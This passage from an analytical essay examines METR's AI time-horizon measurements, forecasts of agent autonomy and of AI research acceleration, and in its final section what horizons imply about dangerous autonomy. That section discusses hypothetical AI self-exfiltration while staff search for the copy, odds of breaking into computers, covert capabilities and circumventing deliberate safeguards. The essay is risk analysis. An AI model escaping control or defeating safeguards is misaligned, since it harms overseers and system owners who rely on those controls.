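OpenAI's success rates suggest faster growth. Its agents completed 23% of research tasks of two to four hours in March and 46% in October. On a logistic curve with β = 0.6, that is 1.75 doublings in seven months, or one every four months, nearly as fast as METR's trend. So the horizon on real work seems to have grown quickly near 50% success and slowly at 80%. OpenAI may also have given its agents different tasks in October than in March, which would affect both figures. There is too little evidence to decide between a constant factor and slower growth, and the answer may depend on how reliable the agent has to be.

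### Adding surprises to the formula

The slip-and-repair formula can be extended to show how surprises would produce slower growth. Suppose an agent also meets surprises, meaning hidden difficulties and outside changes, at a rate of s per minute of human time, and overcomes each with probability q. Its hazard becomes

e(1 − r) + s(1 − q)

and its 50% horizon is ln 2 divided by this sum. The next table is an illustration with invented numbers. The agent starts with a hazard of 0.005 per minute from unrepaired slips and overcomes only one surprise in five (q = 0.2). On tidy tasks it meets a surprise every 1,000 minutes (s = 0.001), and on messy tasks every 100 minutes (s = 0.01).

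| Change in the agent | Horizon on tidy tasks | Horizon on messy tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 120 minutes | 53 minutes |
| Half as many unrepaired slips | 210 minutes | 66 minutes |
| Overcomes 60% of surprises | 128 minutes | 77 minutes |
| Both | 239 minutes | 107 minutes |

Halving the unrepaired slips lengthens the tidy horizon by 75% but the messy one by only about 25%. Even if the agent stopped slipping altogether, its messy horizon would be only 87 minutes, because the surprises would remain. A forecaster who extended the tidy trend would badly overestimate this agent's progress on messy work.

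The opposite error is also possible. If an agent improves from overcoming 20% of surprises to overcoming 60%, its horizon grows by 44% on messy tasks but by only 7% on tidy ones. Researchers who tested agents only on the tidy suite would probably miss the improvement, because 7% is far smaller than the margin of error on any model's horizon.

The formula also implies that an agent with a 40-hour horizon has a total hazard of about 0.0003 per minute of human time, or one fatal failure every 58 hours. If METR's newest tasks confronted the agent with a surprise once every eight hours, it would have to overcome at least 86% of them to reach that horizon, even if it made no other mistakes. If surprises came less than once every 58 hours, it could reach the same horizon without overcoming any. The disagreement over whether horizons capture recovery or routine chaining is therefore partly about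 how often surprises occur. Reviewers could measure this by reading transcripts from the longer tasks and recording how often agents met something that blocked their plan.

Three simplifications limit the illustration. It assumes a constant hazard, which METR's repeated runs do not clearly support. It gives every surprise the same chance of making the agent fail, although agents recover much more often from faults that produce an error message. It also ignores the time people lose to surprises. If each surprise delayed people by 20 minutes, the first row's horizons would be about 122 minutes on tidy tasks and 64 on messy ones. If each delayed them by 160 minutes, the two horizons would be equal, even though the agent would be no better at overcoming surprises.

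### Forecasts of reliable work

An agent that fails half the time needs somebody to check its work, so forecasts of autonomy often depend on 80% or 99% horizons. These horizons are much less certain than the 50% horizon because they depend on the part of the curve where METR has seen few failures.

Three curves can share a 50% horizon of 40 hours and still disagree widely about reliable work.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
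| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant hazard | 13 hours | 35 minutes |
| Logistic, β = 0.6 | 8 hours | 12 minutes |
| Weibull, k = 0.71 | 8 hours | 6 minutes |

The last two agree at both 50% and 80%, so a dataset the size of METR's current one would hardly distinguish them, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of two. Kwa's note estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, more than TH1.1 has in total. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, and METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero.

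Even the 80% horizon depends partly on the fitted curve. METR's logistic curve has only two parameters, so, as Kwa explains, an agent that improves on the hardest tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that 50% and 80% horizons doubled every 207 and 204 days, respectively. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* thought that 80% horizons had since returned to their older, slower growth after a burst that ended with o3. If so, forecasts based on the 50% trend will be too early for any work that needs reliability. Another commenter instead suspected noise in the latest 50% estimates, which would make the 50% trend itself misleading.

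An 80% horizon is also ambiguous. It could be the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time on a task of typical difficulty, or the length at which its success averages 80% over all tasks, including the unusually hard ones. The hard tasks lower the average, so the second horizon is shorter. According to Zhao, Moss's analysis of METR's data shows that the two horizons differ by about a factor of ten. If horizons double every 3.6 months, forecasts based on them differ by about a year. At 50% success the two horizons nearly coincide, because unusually easy and unusually hard tasks roughly cancel out.

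Mahendrakar (2026) argues that the constant-hazard and logistic accounts describe different levels of the same data, and recommends publishing how often an agent succeeds on each task over repeated attempts. These success rates would help forecasters judge which work an agent can do reliably. Whatever the agent's average horizon, a customer could now delegate jobs that resemble the tasks it always completes, but not jobs that resemble the tasks it always fails.

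Recovery from obstacles affects horizons at high success rates far more than the 50% horizon. Suppose an agent would have a two-hour horizon if nothing blocked it, but a fixed share of tasks of every length contains a blocker it never gets past.

| Share of tasks with a blocker | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 120 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 5% | 106 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 15% | 79 minutes | 5 minutes |

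If blockers make an agent fail 15% of tasks, its 50% horizon falls by about a third, but its 80% horizon falls to a fifth, because it must succeed on 94% of the other tasks to reach 80% overall. Impossible tasks have the same effect, and Naam lists them among the objections to his comparison with METR's chart. An employee, unlike METR, may ask an agent for something that nobody could do. Blockers and impossible tasks could account for a good part of the gap Naam finds at 80% success, but a constant share of them would not explain why he finds it widening.

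### How forecasters use the trend

Forecasters who relied on METR's trend have often been too cautious. On January 14, 2026, Cotra predicted the longest horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The best at the time was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 by December. She allowed for faster recent growth and gave a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. Less than two months later, after METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, she wrote that her forecasts already seemed much too conservative and raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours.

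In November, METR measured a time horizon of about 40 hours for the best public models on its new suite. That is the top of Cotra's January range and less than half of her revised guess. This doesn't settle which forecast was better, because Cotra was predicting performance on tasks like those in the older suite, and she doubted that METR could build enough longer ones to measure it. The newer suite is more open-ended, which might have shortened the measured horizon.

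Cotra also doubts that the measure will still make sense at several weeks of work. Because long projects tend to divide into shorter tasks, an agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might keep a project of any size moving. Some agents would manage the project and split up the work, others would do the pieces, and written records would replace one person's memory of the whole project. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. Cunningham has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need.

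An unexpected obstacle can invalidate the assumptions behind this division of labour, and an agent that sees only its own piece may not know that the obstacle affects the others. If the online shop's service changed its login method in the middle of a large project, the agent that noticed would have to tell the manager, and the manager would have to revise pieces that other agents had already finished. An agent with an 80-hour horizon on self-contained tasks has not shown that it can coordinate changes like these.

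Kwa also points out that METR's tasks are self-contained, while most work that takes people months involves other people. A three-year horizon might mean that an agent can replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or someone who works entirely alone. METR's suite had no tasks with repeated exchanges between an agent and a person, so its results cannot distinguish these cases.

Some forecasts assume that growth will speed up further. The argument is that an AI as capable as a person in every respect could work on a task of any length, so its horizon would be infinite, and a horizon that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite. Kwa considers this a good argument, but the predicted dates depend heavily on whether each doubling is easier or harder than the last. In a model by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, changing the parameter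 that controls this moves the predicted arrival of the first fully automated programmer anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and there is little data from which to estimate that parameter.

A gradual change in doubling time has little effect on forecasts at first. If each doubling takes exactly 3.6 months, an agent with a 40-hour horizon reaches 2,000 hours in about 20 months. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, it gets there in 16 months, and if each takes 10% more, in about 26. After one year, the three horizons would be about 400, 580 and 320 hours, differences that fall mostly within METR's usual margin of error of about a factor of two in each direction. After two years, they would be about 4,000, 55,000 and 1,600 hours, far enough apart to distinguish. Reaching 100,000 hours would take 41, 25 and 70 months, in the same order.

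Better recovery could speed up the growth of time horizons. In the slip-and-repair formula, an agent that repairs 90% of its slips doubles its horizon by reaching 95%, and doubles it again by reaching 97.5%. If the share of repaired slips rose by one percentage point a month, the first doubling would take five months, the second two and a half, and the third just over one. Growth would speed up this way only if the agent got better at every kind of obstacle. If it repaired all its own slips but overcame only one surprise in five, the surprises would limit its horizon and growth would slow down.

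Limits on scaling up training could also slow the trend. *METR Time Horizons* attributes much of the fast growth since 2024 to reinforcement learning, which companies have been scaling up much faster than their total computing power. They cannot keep up that pace once reinforcement learning uses a large share of their computing power. The post's best guess was that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 and return to a doubling every seven months. The November figure of 3.6 months shows no slowdown yet.

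The same post guessed that AI companies would double the speed of their research once models had horizons of about six months, perhaps in early 2028. That date now looks too late. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, discusses a METR investigation which found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued. Because research also depends on computing power, Cotra estimates that AI must be multiplying the work of Anthropic's researchers by about ten to produce this effect. She calculates that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Outsiders cannot check the cause, because Anthropic had METR redact most of the evidence that the investigators found most informative.

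This acceleration came when the best public models had horizons of about a week. Companies also use stronger models internally, but a more basic explanation may be that research inside a company does not require full autonomy. When an agent gets stuck on an unexpected obstacle, a researcher can explain what went wrong and restart it. A horizon measured on tasks with few such obstacles may therefore predict how much agents help people better than it predicts what they can do alone.

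Kwa points out that even if an agent needs help half as often when its horizon doubles, the remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take a person longer to resolve. If an agent goes from needing 15 minutes of help four times a day to needing 30 minutes twice a day, its supervisor still spends an hour a day helping it.

### Dangerous autonomy

METR began measuring horizons partly to learn when AI could do serious harm on its own. Kwa and colleagues mention AI developing weapons of mass destruction, or copying itself and adapting outside human control. An AI attempting either would face conditions that METR's task suites mostly leave out. It would have no tests to confirm its progress, people or other systems might oppose it, and a single mistake might reveal the attempt.

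A long horizon on tidy tasks could therefore overstate what an AI could do in such a situation. Suppose an agent with a 40-hour horizon had to keep a copy of itself running on rented servers while the provider's security staff looked for it. METR's suites hardly test outside changes like the ones the staff would make. If the agent had to succeed 99% of the time, its relevant horizon on the curves above would be between 6 and 35 minutes, even before anyone opposed it.

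A short horizon is also less reassuring than it seems, because the 50% success threshold is a convention and an attacker may not need to succeed half the time. An agent with a 10% chance of breaking into one computer has an 88% chance of breaking into at least one of 20, if the attempts are independent and a failure doesn't hinder later attempts. If the first failure alerts defenders who then block further attempts, the chance stays near 10%. How much recovery a harmful task requires therefore depends on whether mistakes can be undone, which a horizon does not measure.

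Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a similar distinction in arguing the other side, that misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. The argument also relies on the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic lists as limitations that it may have underestimated these capabilities and that they may change suddenly as models grow.

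METR reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

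If limited capabilities are the main reason for thinking a model safe, it matters which capabilities researchers have measured. On the current trend, a reassuringly short horizon goes out of date within months. A horizon measured on orderly tasks may also miss the abilities that matter most, because an agent could improve quickly at dealing with surprises while its measured horizon hardly changed, like the hypothetical agent whose horizon on tidy tasks rose by only 7%.

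METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR had much fuller access for this review, including to private data.

Better recovery can be dangerous, because many safeguards are obstacles that people have deliberately put in an agent's way. An employer wants an agent to get around a folder that is read-only by accident, but if an administrator locked the folder to keep the agent out, getting around it defeats a safeguard. Tests could measure both recovery and restraint by planting some obstacles that the agent should get around and others at which it should stop and ask. A time horizon is based only on whether agents finish tasks, so it cannot show whether an agent can tell these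 obstacles apart.
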